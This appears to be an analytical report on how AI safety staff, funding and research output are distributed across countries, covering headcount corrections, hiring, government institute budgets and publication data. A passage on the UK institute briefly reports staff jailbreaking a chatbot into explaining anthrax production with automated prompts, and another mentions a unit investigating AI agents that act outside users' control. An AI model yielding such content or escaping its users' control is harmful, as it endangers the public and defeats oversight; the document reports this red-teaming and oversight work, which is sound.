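The technical table has a single Chinese group, led by Yaodong Yang at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, less than 2% of the active total. Adding China's 35 policy FTEs brings its total to 45, about 4% of the 1,093 FTEs in both tables.

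A lack of AI researchers can't explain China's small number. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), the United States and China train and recruit the most leading AI researchers and are pulling further ahead, while Europe is losing ground. If safety researchers were spread like AI researchers in general, China would have far more of them than Britain. Either China has few safety jobs for its researchers, or McAleese missed many of the people who do this work.

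ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* supports the first explanation. The writer met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, but found only "a handful of positions" outside poorly funded doctoral study. People in San Francisco, Washington or London can have well-paid careers in AI safety. This is one writer's experience rather than a count, and it applies more to paid work at independent organisations than to university research.

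### How far the criticisms could move the shares

Readers who commented on McAleese's post objected mainly that it left out Chinese groups, undercounted university researchers and overcounted institutes with a broad remit. He largely agreed. Correcting each problem would change the national shares by a different amount, and not always in the expected direction.

A researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that many Chinese groups were "notably missing" from the technical table, including a Beijing laboratory that openly describes its work as AI safety. He suggested looking through Chinese research institutes, and McAleese asked readers to send any names he had missed.

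The count would have to be missing many people to change the overall picture. Raising China's share of technical FTEs to 10% would take about 56 uncounted people there, or five or six groups the size of Yang's. Raising it to 20% would take about 139, or fourteen such groups. Six seems quite possible in a country with so many universities, but fourteen is less certain and depends on whether ordinary work on making models reliable counts as AI safety.

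The same commenter argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, not everyone working on AI safety. Many academics do safety research without belonging to such an organisation or using the label. The counts for listed organisations could also be too low. McAleese gave the Berkeley center 10 FTEs, while the commenter estimated 18. McAleese accepted that his figure was only a proxy for the size of the field and said he might add a category for people outside safety organisations.

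His own post contains some evidence of the missing academics. In 2022 he found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, and by 2025 there were over 300. Researchers choose these labels themselves, and many who use this one probably study AI governance in the broad sense. But most of them are unlikely to be counted in a table of 45 organisations.

Correcting the size of the listed university groups would increase the American share. The technical table has 15 active groups led by professors or based at university centres, with 126 FTEs, 101 of them in the United States. If every group were too small by the same factor as the Berkeley center, the correction would add about 81 people in the United States, 12 in Britain and 8 in China, leaving China with less than 3% of the technical total. Adding groups that McAleese missed could lower the American share if many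 of them are in Asia, so the overall effect of the academic undercount on national shares is unclear.

The objection about broad institutes mainly affects the headcount for Britain. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, wrote that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs worked on questions specific to the most advanced AI, and the rest on wider topics in AI ethics and the humanities. He expected the same problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he might have overestimated some fractions and could lower the Leverhulme figure.

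Counting only a quarter of the staff at Leverhulme, Ada Lovelace and AI Now would remove 30 FTEs from the British total and 11 from the American one, lowering the UK's share of policy staff from 30% to 26%. Under the broad definition, McAleese would keep the original figures but need to add many more organisations elsewhere, such as the "responsible AI" programmes at American universities that the commenter from Berkeley mentioned.

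The same Leverhulme researcher asked why some AI companies' policy teams were missing. Both tables omit many company staff. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column from March 2026, reports a count by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese counts 105 FTEs at the first three across both tables, and none at xAI.

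Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, while McAleese counted 40. Some of the difference comes from Glass.ai's broader definition, which included people who protect users' mental health, people on temporary safety fellowships and outsiders who report security flaws for a reward. Some may also come from hiring in the six months between the counts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the columnist that the estimates were too low, but declined to give their own.

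Replacing McAleese's 105 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the four companies' share of the whole field from 10% to 27%. At least 79 of the 268 extra people would be at Anthropic, in San Francisco. OpenAI and xAI are also American, so the correction would probably raise the US share more than the British one. McAleese's tables include no Chinese AI company. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, by the contractor who mapped the field for MATS, reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, had almost no safety team. Neither count covers safety staff at Alibaba or other large Chinese developers.

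The map that the contractor helped compile may eventually replace McAleese's tables. The work took several weeks in spring 2026 and relied almost entirely on public information. The goal was to list every organisation working on AI safety, with its headcount and annual spending. MATS owns the data and planned to publish a report later that year, but doesn't appear to have done so by early December. The contractor's notes describe only a few of the organisations and give no totals by country.

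Those few cases show some gaps in McAleese's work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group founded by a former member of Congress, had 34 employees in the contractor's count and probably spent more than $20 million a year. McAleese missed it, though it is larger than any American organisation in his policy table. The contractor also found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, to which McAleese gives 10 FTEs, had no staff of its own.

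Safety researchers at some employers are difficult to count. Safe Superintelligence, run by a former OpenAI chief scientist, had raised $3 billion and employed an estimated 50 people. According to the contractor, its entire public output was a 217-word statement and a link for applicants. Counting all 50 as safety researchers would add more people than METR employs, based only on the company's name and mission statement.

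The table below applies some of these corrections to the policy staff, one at a time. No row assigns the unplaced organisations to a location, so the shares don't add up to 100%.

| Change to the policy table | United States | United Kingdom | Rest of Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37% | 30% | 16% | 7% |
| Count a quarter of the staff at three broad institutes | 38% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
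| Add Americans for Responsible Innovation | 41% | 28% | 15% | 7% |
| Leave out the US, UK and EU government bodies | 42% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| Double China's staff from 35 to 70 | 34% | 28% | 15% | 13% |

The United States and the UK stay first and second in every row, and together have between 62% and 72% of the policy staff. Continental Europe's third place is less secure, since China overtakes it when the government bodies are left out. None of the corrections raises the count for India, Africa or Latin America, because McAleese found no organisations there.

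### Policy staff in Washington, London and Brussels

McAleese's table lists far more policy staff in London than in Washington. Of the UK's 146 policy FTEs, 110 are at organisations in London, 28 in Cambridge and 8 in Oxford. Washington has about 30, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most of the other American organisations are in the San Francisco area or work remotely.

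This ranking probably reflects McAleese's search more than it reflects the two cities. Adding Americans for Responsible Innovation alone would double Washington's total to 64. The table also leaves out RAND, a large research organisation with an office just outside Washington, where some staff study risks from advanced AI. Think tanks that cover defence, trade and technology together are common in Washington, and a search for AI safety organisations can easily miss them. London's groups are more likely to specialise in AI, which makes them easier to find and count.

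In Brussels, by contrast, all 50 FTEs work for the European AI Office, apart from any staff The Future Society has there. Officials responsible for the EU's AI rules probably have more independent specialists nearby than the table shows. For example, it omits the European Union team that Astralis funds at the Institute for Law & AI. The Brussels figure is best read as a count of one public body's staff.

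The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is an example of a British organisation that can add to American capacity. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 40 full-time staff, including visiting researchers, at the end of the year, up from about 30 at the start. The year-end figure matches McAleese's entry. GovAI moved its main office from Oxford to London in April 2025, and its staff count as British under any rule based on the main office.

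Much of GovAI's growth is focused on American policy. In October 2025 it ran its first fellowship in Washington, a three-month programme in which participants research AI policy under supervision. It also recruited two visiting researchers to work on American policy and hired a coordinator for the Washington programme. Its plans for 2026 included a larger Washington fellowship, a course for staff of Congress and the executive branch, and a bigger permanent presence in the city.

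GovAI doesn't say how many of the 40 work in Washington. If ten did, counting by workplace would lower the UK's policy total from 146 to 136 and raise the American total from 180 to 190, changing each country's share by about two percentage points. Counting by the government that staff try to influence would move more people, because GovAI's London researchers write about American jobs, data centres and export policy, though they also advise the British government and the EU.

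Fellowships such as GovAI's also affect later headcounts in their host cities, because fellows get to know local institutions and may stay there to work. GovAI hosted either 81 or 74 fellows in 2025 (its report gives both figures) and planned to host around 100 in 2026. About 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Recent graduates have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Senate, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

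A headcount by place of work doesn't show where people come from. GovAI's staff costs include visas, so some of its London employees must have moved there from abroad. An Indian researcher who takes a job at GovAI counts toward Britain's total rather than India's, even if she later returns to advise the Indian government.

### Job openings and who gets hired

Current vacancies could show whether new jobs are spreading beyond these cities, but the two most useful published analyses don't break them down by city. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) covers the job board of 80,000 Hours, a British charity that gives career advice. The board posted an average of 105 AI-related roles a month in 2024, up from 63 in 2023. Nonprofits offered the most jobs, though 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this may be because it is a nonprofit that works with other nonprofits. The figures include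 only jobs that the charity knows about and thinks could help reduce the largest risks from AI.

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) avoids that selection by copying vacancies directly from employers' hiring systems. On 17 June 2026 it found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample includes only organisations with machine-readable hiring systems, so it favours larger and better-equipped employers and would miss, for example, a small group in Nairobi that advertises by email.

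The shortage of junior jobs affects where AI safety researchers work, because most experienced researchers are in places that already have AI safety organisations. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they looked for. Technical organisations lacked senior people to supervise newcomers, so they preferred to hire people who could already work independently. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew.

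Such hiring can preserve an existing concentration even if no employer cares about nationality. A graduate in São Paulo may write a good paper, but is less likely to have worked with anyone in Berkeley or London who can recommend her. For policy jobs, employers also wanted direct experience of government, such as knowledge of the US Congress. Ten years in Kenya's civil service might teach someone a lot about policy but not help them much in getting a job in Washington. MATS chose which organisations to interview from its own knowledge of the field, and held fewer interviews about policy than about technical work. Its findings therefore describe established employers better than new ones elsewhere.

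The shortage of experienced people also helps explain why money alone doesn't spread jobs more widely. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, describes METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. In August 2026 METR had 35 staff, four more than in McAleese's table, and offered salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise the money it needed but couldn't find enough suitable people.

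Yet many people want to enter the field. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, almost twice as many as the year before, and had room for about one in 220. Barnes and GovAI are describing different groups, because METR wants people who can already do difficult technical work, while most GovAI applicants are trying to start a career. An organisation that trained newcomers in another country might find plenty of applicants but would still need experienced people to teach them.

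GovAI doesn't publish its applicants' countries. Even if it did, the figures would include only people who had heard of GovAI, could work in English and thought they could move to London or Washington. A survey of trainees is biased further because it includes only people the programme has already chosen. Low numbers from Brazil in either source could mean that few Brazilians cared about AI safety, or that few had heard of the programme or expected to get in.

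Career advice can also steer people towards the existing centres. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rodriguez (2026) urges listeners to apply for AI safety jobs before Christmas. The employers she names include METR, Apollo Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and groups that promote laws in American states. None is known to be based in China, India, Africa or Latin America. Her advice follows priorities that Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving set out for when little time remains: influencing AI companies, working on policy that can change quickly, or doing research that produces useful results soon. People who expect 2027 to be critical have reason to work near the companies and governments that already have the most influence over AI, while those who expect the problem to last for decades have more reason to help build an organisation in Delhi or Lagos.

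## Government bodies: budgets, staff and powers

McAleese's headcount gave the UK's AI Security Institute 75 full-time equivalents and the European AI Office 50, but the institute has over 100 technical staff and the office has over 125 people in all. Governments also publish budgets for such bodies, but these are hard to compare across countries because the published sums often mean different things.

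A minister may pledge a sum in a speech. A department then plans or requests the money, and a legislature appropriates it, which allows the department to spend it. The amount spent appears only in the accounts, a year or more later. The United States has a further step, authorisation, in which Congress passes a law that allows a programme to receive up to a certain amount but doesn't provide the money.

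The table below is current as of November 2026 unless another date is stated. None of the sums is a record of spending. An empty cell means there is no confirmed official figure.

| Body | Money and period | Staff | Access to models | Legal power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Planned: £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million a year to 2029/30. Pledged in October 2026: £120 million more, no years given | over 100 technical staff, plus others | before release, by agreement | none |
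| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Appropriated: $10 million for fiscal 2026. Requested: $28 million for fiscal 2027 | | by voluntary agreement | none |
| European AI Office | | over 125 | can demand it | can investigate and fine, since August 2026 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Pledged in 2024: C$50 million over five years | | | none |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Pledged in 2025: A$29.9 million | | | none |
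| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Pledged in 2022: S$50 million for the university centre that hosts it | | | none |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | | | | none |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | | | | none |
| France's INESIA | | | | none |
| India AI Safety Institute | Reported plan: ₹20.46 crore for the wider programme it belongs to | | | none |
| Kenya | | | | |

### The British institute's £360 million

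Staff at the AI Security Institute try to make AI models do things their developers have trained them to refuse. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax by sending it thousands of automated prompts. The article reports that the institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, but doesn't state which years the funding covers.

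DSIT, the science and technology department that the institute belongs to, allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). That totals £306 million, which is £54 million less than the £360 million figure. The difference might come from the institute's first two years, or from outside the research budget that DSIT published.

The annual figure depends heavily on the period over which the £360 million is spread. It would be £120 million a year over three years, or about £51 million a year over the seven financial years from 2023 to 2030. The £66 million for 2025/26 is therefore a much safer basis for comparison with other countries, and the AI Security Institute gives the same annual sum on its website.

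The New York Times compares the £360 million, which covers several years, with the roughly $10 million that the American centre would receive in 2026. For a single year, the British institute's funding is £66 million, or about $88 million at the article's exchange rate, which is about nine times the American figure. Using the multi-year total would give a ratio of 48.

Before October 2026, the institute's budget was due to shrink slightly. DSIT described the £60 million a year as enough to maintain current operations, but a flat sum buys less each year as wages and prices rise. DSIT also said its figures were a guide and might not match actual spending, because it planned to move money between programmes and years.

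HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists the same sum among the Budget measures. The announcement doesn't give a spending period. If the money were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year, two thirds more than under the earlier plan.

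The new £120 million and the £240 million planned for 2026/27 to 2029/30 also add up to £360 million. This is probably a coincidence, since The New York Times published its figure about five months before the Treasury's announcement.

The institute's website lists over 100 technical staff and separate policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total staff must be higher than the newspaper's "roughly 100". Both figures may come from the same count of technical staff. By either figure, the institute is among the largest employers in the field and larger than any group in McAleese's tables.

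Pay limits how fast it can grow. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, well under half of METR's top offer. Some people accept the lower salary for a few years of public service, including the 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards.

### What Congress has done for the American centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

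The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million. This includes the $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received over two years from a federal technology fund. The $10 million figure is better for judging what Congress has chosen to give CAISI, and the $15 million figure is better for judging what CAISI can do this year. The loan can't support permanent staff unless Congress replaces it.

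Some of the disagreement over how far the US lags behind Britain comes from the choice of figure for CAISI's funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, which is $88 million divided by $15 million. Using $10 million instead gives almost nine times. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, so CAISI probably has a few dozen people at most. Transformer is an AI news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

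The Trump administration has asked Congress to increase CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). IFP puts the same request at $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and an additional $16 million. The request would also cut laboratory programmes at NIST, which houses CAISI, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

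By mid-November 2026, Congress had taken several steps but had not settled the 2027 budget:

- A House bill would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) dates the House science committee's vote to 25 June, and FedScoop reports that it was unanimous.
- A House spending proposal would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested. Gates and Szakal's summary of it has no separate line for CAISI.
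- In the Senate, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft for committee debate on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

The first of these would not by itself give CAISI any money. If Congress authorised $20 million and appropriated $10 million, CAISI would have $10 million. The bill's main benefit would be that a later administration could not easily close CAISI, because Congress would have established it by law.

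Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. Transformer's sources attributed the bill's lower figure to House rules, under which a bill of this kind can't authorise more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, in this case $20 million. If they are right, the low figure is a poor measure of CAISI's support in Congress.

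IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do the tasks the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. IFP estimated how many people each task would require and put the cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. The largest task was developing tests and standards, at $24.6 million. Running tests and monitoring the state of AI came to $13.7 million, outside coordination to $10.2 million, and bringing expertise into government to $3.5 million. Support staff, contractors, computing power and other costs make up the remaining $32 million.

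A smaller, $26 million version would run basic tests and set minimal standards but have little capacity to work with companies or foreign governments. The administration's request is close to this version. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that could carry out large cyberattacks with much less human help than their predecessors.

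The $84 million is close to the British institute's $88 million, but this is weak evidence for either figure. The two aren't independent, because IFP checked its staffing estimates against those of similar bodies, including the British one.

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it devoted the same share of its government budget as Britain does, which looks too high. US federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, so scaling up Britain's $88 million gives about $350 million. IFP may have used a different British total or a narrower definition of the budget. Even $350 million is more than twenty times CAISI's current funding.

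### Capacity outside the institutes

The US government can do more about advanced AI than CAISI's budget suggests, because other agencies have larger staffs and stronger powers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave several of them formal roles. Senator Ted Budd (2026) summarises the order's main provisions in a letter to two White House officials.

The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers.

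None of this work appears in CAISI's $10 million. The NSA, an intelligence agency, has long experience of breaking into computer systems and can draw on expertise that CAISI would have to hire. But because the process is classified, outsiders cannot measure the NSA's contribution. Total American government capacity is therefore CAISI's published budget plus an unknown and possibly much larger amount.

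The order covers cyber capabilities, so it adds less to American capacity on other risks. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, IFP expects CAISI to develop tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which already have specialists. IFP also suggests that agencies lend staff to CAISI without charge, which would increase its capacity but not its budget.

A formal role doesn't guarantee that an agency can do the work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is responsible for defending American power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, but according to IFP, it still didn't have access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic released the model. The British institute, the only government body outside the United States with access, published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it.

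The administration can evidently stop a company from offering a model, a power that CAISI, the government's testing body, lacks. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI's head was reportedly briefed on the technical capabilities of one of the Anthropic models, and his office appears to have tested it days before Anthropic had to take it offline. But the decision depended mostly on presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

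CAISI has lost influence in other ways. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, arguing that public findings help American researchers and companies. He cited its published tests, which found serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

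The end of publication also affects countries with no testing body. A ministry in Ghana or Peru could read CAISI's report on a DeepSeek model before deciding whether to use the model in public services, but it can't read a classified assessment. Small governments have good reason to rely on other countries' tests, because running their own would take scarce specialists and a company's permission. The British institute helps by publishing much of its research and giving away Inspect, its software for testing models, though it shares some findings only with selected agencies and companies.

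Britain also has capacity outside its institute. The October announcement included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, £60 million for a cyber defence programme and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in important computer systems. Professional Security's summary of the Budget also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that act outside their users' control. The four items total £335 million, nearly three times the new money for the institute.

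Only part of that is AI safety in the narrow sense. The agentic security unit fits that definition well, but monitoring diseases and repairing vulnerable software would be useful even if AI stopped improving. The biosecurity initiative also includes a £100 million laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in model credits. These credits should not be added to the public money, because they are valued at the companies' own prices, which may be well above the cost of providing them.

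### Access to models and the power to demand it

A testing body needs access to models, preferably before release. The British institute gets this access through agreements with companies. It has found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and companies often fix the problems it reports. But it has no regulatory power, so a company could refuse access or release a model despite its warnings.

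How much access the institute has to companies' development work is unclear. The institute claims on its website to have "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reports that its researchers don't receive information about how companies train and create the leading models. Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details of training. The institute would then know more about how a model behaves than about why it behaves that way.

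CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements, and outsiders have less evidence of what it achieves with them. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or the companies or the administration may have preferred not to publish what it found.

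A draft law by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would move CAISI out of NIST and let it license the independent bodies that audit AI companies. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. The narrower House bill would provide only for a study of whether CAISI should move or gain new powers.

The European AI Office is the only body in the table that can compel companies. The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and extra rules for the most capable ones. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

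The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Most of the companies affected are therefore American, and the office has more legal power over their models than CAISI does. Enforcement began only a few months ago, so it is too early to tell how far the office will use these powers or whether it has enough technical staff to check what companies tell it.

The European AI Office's 125 staff shouldn't be compared directly with the British institute's 100, because only some of the office's units deal with the most capable models. The office also promotes AI research, supports European companies and helps coordinate the rest of the AI Act. This may be why McAleese, who tried to count only the people working on AI safety, counted 50 there. More of the 125 would count under the broad sense of AI safety.

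Access to AI models depends on location as well as money. An institute in Nairobi with the British institute's budget would still need Anthropic or OpenAI to agree to early tests, and those companies have more reason to cooperate with a government that can regulate them or buy from them. The EU has used the size of its market to require access by law. Few poorer countries could do the same alone, because a company might prefer to leave a small market.

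### Smaller institutes, and India

The New York Times names Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as countries with similar institutes. South Korea has one too. China's counterpart is organised differently, and its staff and budget are hard to separate from those of its member institutions.

Canada pledged C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million (about US$7 million at recent exchange rates) a year. That is not far below the appropriation for the US CAISI, although Canada has about an eighth as many people. Australia pledged A$29.9 million in late 2025 and opened its institute in 2026, after a visit by Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer. The pledges don't show how much either institute has spent so far.

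Several governments built their institutes inside existing bodies, so their funding is hard to isolate. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre, received its S$50 million two years before it became the country's AI safety institute, so some of that money paid for earlier work on subjects such as privacy. Japan placed its institute in a government agency for information technology, and South Korea in a state electronics research institute. France's INESIA links the country's cybersecurity agency, a national computing institute and other public bodies without being a separate legal entity.

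The governments of these countries may still spend money on AI safety where the budget cell is empty. For example, if a French cybersecurity official spends half the week testing AI models, she adds half a full-time equivalent to the country's capacity, but her salary stays in the cybersecurity budget. The table therefore makes countries with a separate, well-publicised institute look stronger than those that spread the work across ministries.

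India's figure is small even with that allowance. The IndiaAI Mission, a five-year national programme, has a planned budget of ₹10,372 crore (₹103.72 billion, or more than $1 billion). The reported allocation for "safe and trusted AI" is ₹20.46 crore (a little over $2 million), about 0.2% of the programme. Most of the rest is for computing power, start-ups and training.

Spread evenly over five years, the allocation would be under $500,000 a year. The British institute's planned budget for 2025/26 is more than 170 times as large. The ₹20.46 crore is for a whole branch of the programme, which also funds university projects on bias, privacy and tools for explaining AI decisions. These are AI safety in the broad sense, but the amount that goes to testing for catastrophic risks must be smaller and could be close to zero.

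The allocation is a poor measure of India's total spending on relevant work, because other ministries, state governments and publicly funded universities may also pay for it from their general budgets. It does show the government's priorities within its main AI programme, because officials divided a single sum among competing uses, and it is better evidence of those priorities than a foreign foundation's grant list.

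### The international network and Kenya's seat

Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 so that their institutes could compare methods and run joint tests. The network changed its name in late 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten founding members were:

- in Europe: the European Union, France and the United Kingdom
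- in Asia and Oceania: Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea
- in North America: Canada and the United States
- in Africa: Kenya

In February 2026 Kenya was still the only African member, and there were no members from Latin America. China and India were not founders, although both now have institutes. The United States and Britain dominate the founding list less than they dominate grants or jobs, but nearly all the founders are rich countries.

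Africa has a tenth of the network's members, but that doesn't measure its share of the staff or money, because Kenya and the British institute each have one seat. When the network began, Kenya had no testing body comparable to the British one, and there is no confirmed official figure for the staff or money Kenya devotes to the network. Kenya could fill its seat with an official who attends meetings on top of an existing job.

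Kenyan officials can still use the seat to learn how other governments test models, ask for tests in languages such as Swahili, and object to proposed standards that assume equipment African governments don't have. They would need some technical staff of their own to apply those lessons at home.

### The Alignment Project

Governments can also pay for AI safety work in other countries. The Alignment Project, the British institute's fund for alignment research, supports 60 projects with £27 million from the government and outside backers. The UK government opened it to researchers in Britain and "collaborating partners" and offered grants of up to £1 million.

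The average is £450,000 per project. The institute's website still lists its grant funding as more than £15 million, but adding this to the £27 million would probably count some grants twice. AI companies provide part of the £27 million, so not all of it is British public spending.

All 60 projects are British if counted by the funder's location. Some of the money would count toward other countries if it were assigned by where the researchers work, but the two totals don't show how much. Counting it that way would barely change Britain's position, given the institute's own budget and staff, but it could matter a great deal to a country with very little funding. Four average grants would come to about £1.8 million, roughly India's reported five-year allocation for safe and trusted AI.

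## Publications and expert panels: a wider and less concentrated picture

Grant records and headcounts mostly miss university researchers outside safety organisations, but their papers are public. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, sorts AI safety papers by country in its free online Research Almanac. The latest figures cover about 56,000 articles published from 2019 to 2024, of which 21% had an author at an American institution.

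### How the Almanac finds and places articles

The observatory starts with a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles, including preprints. One group of machine learning models picks out the articles about AI, and another model picks out those about AI safety.

The Emerging Technology Observatory defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems perform as intended, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. This definition is close to the broad sense of AI safety, since it covers bias, explainability and resistance to bad data as well as alignment with human intentions. It leaves out most privacy research and much public policy research, so it probably excludes many papers by groups such as GovAI.

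According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, staff began building the safety model by reading the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marking each one as AI safety or not. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of these articles and agreed with staff 75% of the time. Staff then wrote 83 simple rules, mostly based on keywords, dates or places of publication, and trained the model on the labels that the rules produced.

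In a test against the staff's labels, 73% of the articles the model picked were about AI safety, and it found 80% of all the safety articles. At those rates, the total would be about 9% too high. The real error is probably larger, because the staff's sample drew partly on conferences with a lot of safety research. The full collection has a higher share of irrelevant articles, so the model has more chances to pick one by mistake.

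An article counts for a country if at least one author lists an institution there, whatever the author's nationality. For example, an article with two authors in Texas and one in Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan. An article that lists no institutions counts in the world total but not for any country.

### The leading countries

The Almanac has separate figures for highly cited articles, meaning the tenth of each year's articles with the most citations.

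| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |

China's position is much stronger here than in McAleese's headcount, where it had about 4% of the staff. Roughly 14% of its articles are in the highly cited group, about the same share as for American articles. Tsinghua University in Beijing has more highly cited articles than any other institution.

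India published almost 16 times as many articles in 2024 as in 2019, though it started with very few. Only about 4% of its articles are highly cited. The observatory compares each article only with others from the same year, so the low share can't be explained by how recent the articles are. No Indian institution is among the ten with the most articles, so India's output is probably spread across many universities.

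No African or Latin American country is in the top ten for all articles or for highly cited ones. Japan is tenth for all articles with 931, and South Korea is tenth for highly cited ones with 99, so Brazil or South Africa could have published several hundred articles and still not appear.

The Emerging Technology Observatory attributes 25% of all English-language AI articles to China, 14% to the United States and 10% to India. AI safety makes up about 4.5% of American AI articles, 3.9% of German ones and 3.2% of British ones, but only 1.5% of Chinese and 1.2% of Indian ones. Missing Chinese-language papers are unlikely to explain China's low share, because both the safety count and the overall AI count exclude them.

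### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

The observatory published earlier results in 2024 and 2025, and the American share was much higher in both.

| Period | Articles | US share | China share | US share of highly cited | China share of highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

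The first row comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* and the second from its follow-up, *Still a drop in the bucket*.

American researchers' yearly output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so they did not start publishing less. Part of the fall comes from a change of method. The second version implies about 13,500 American articles. The period then moved forward by one year, replacing 2018 with 2024, which was almost certainly a more productive year. The total should therefore have risen, but it fell to 11,829.

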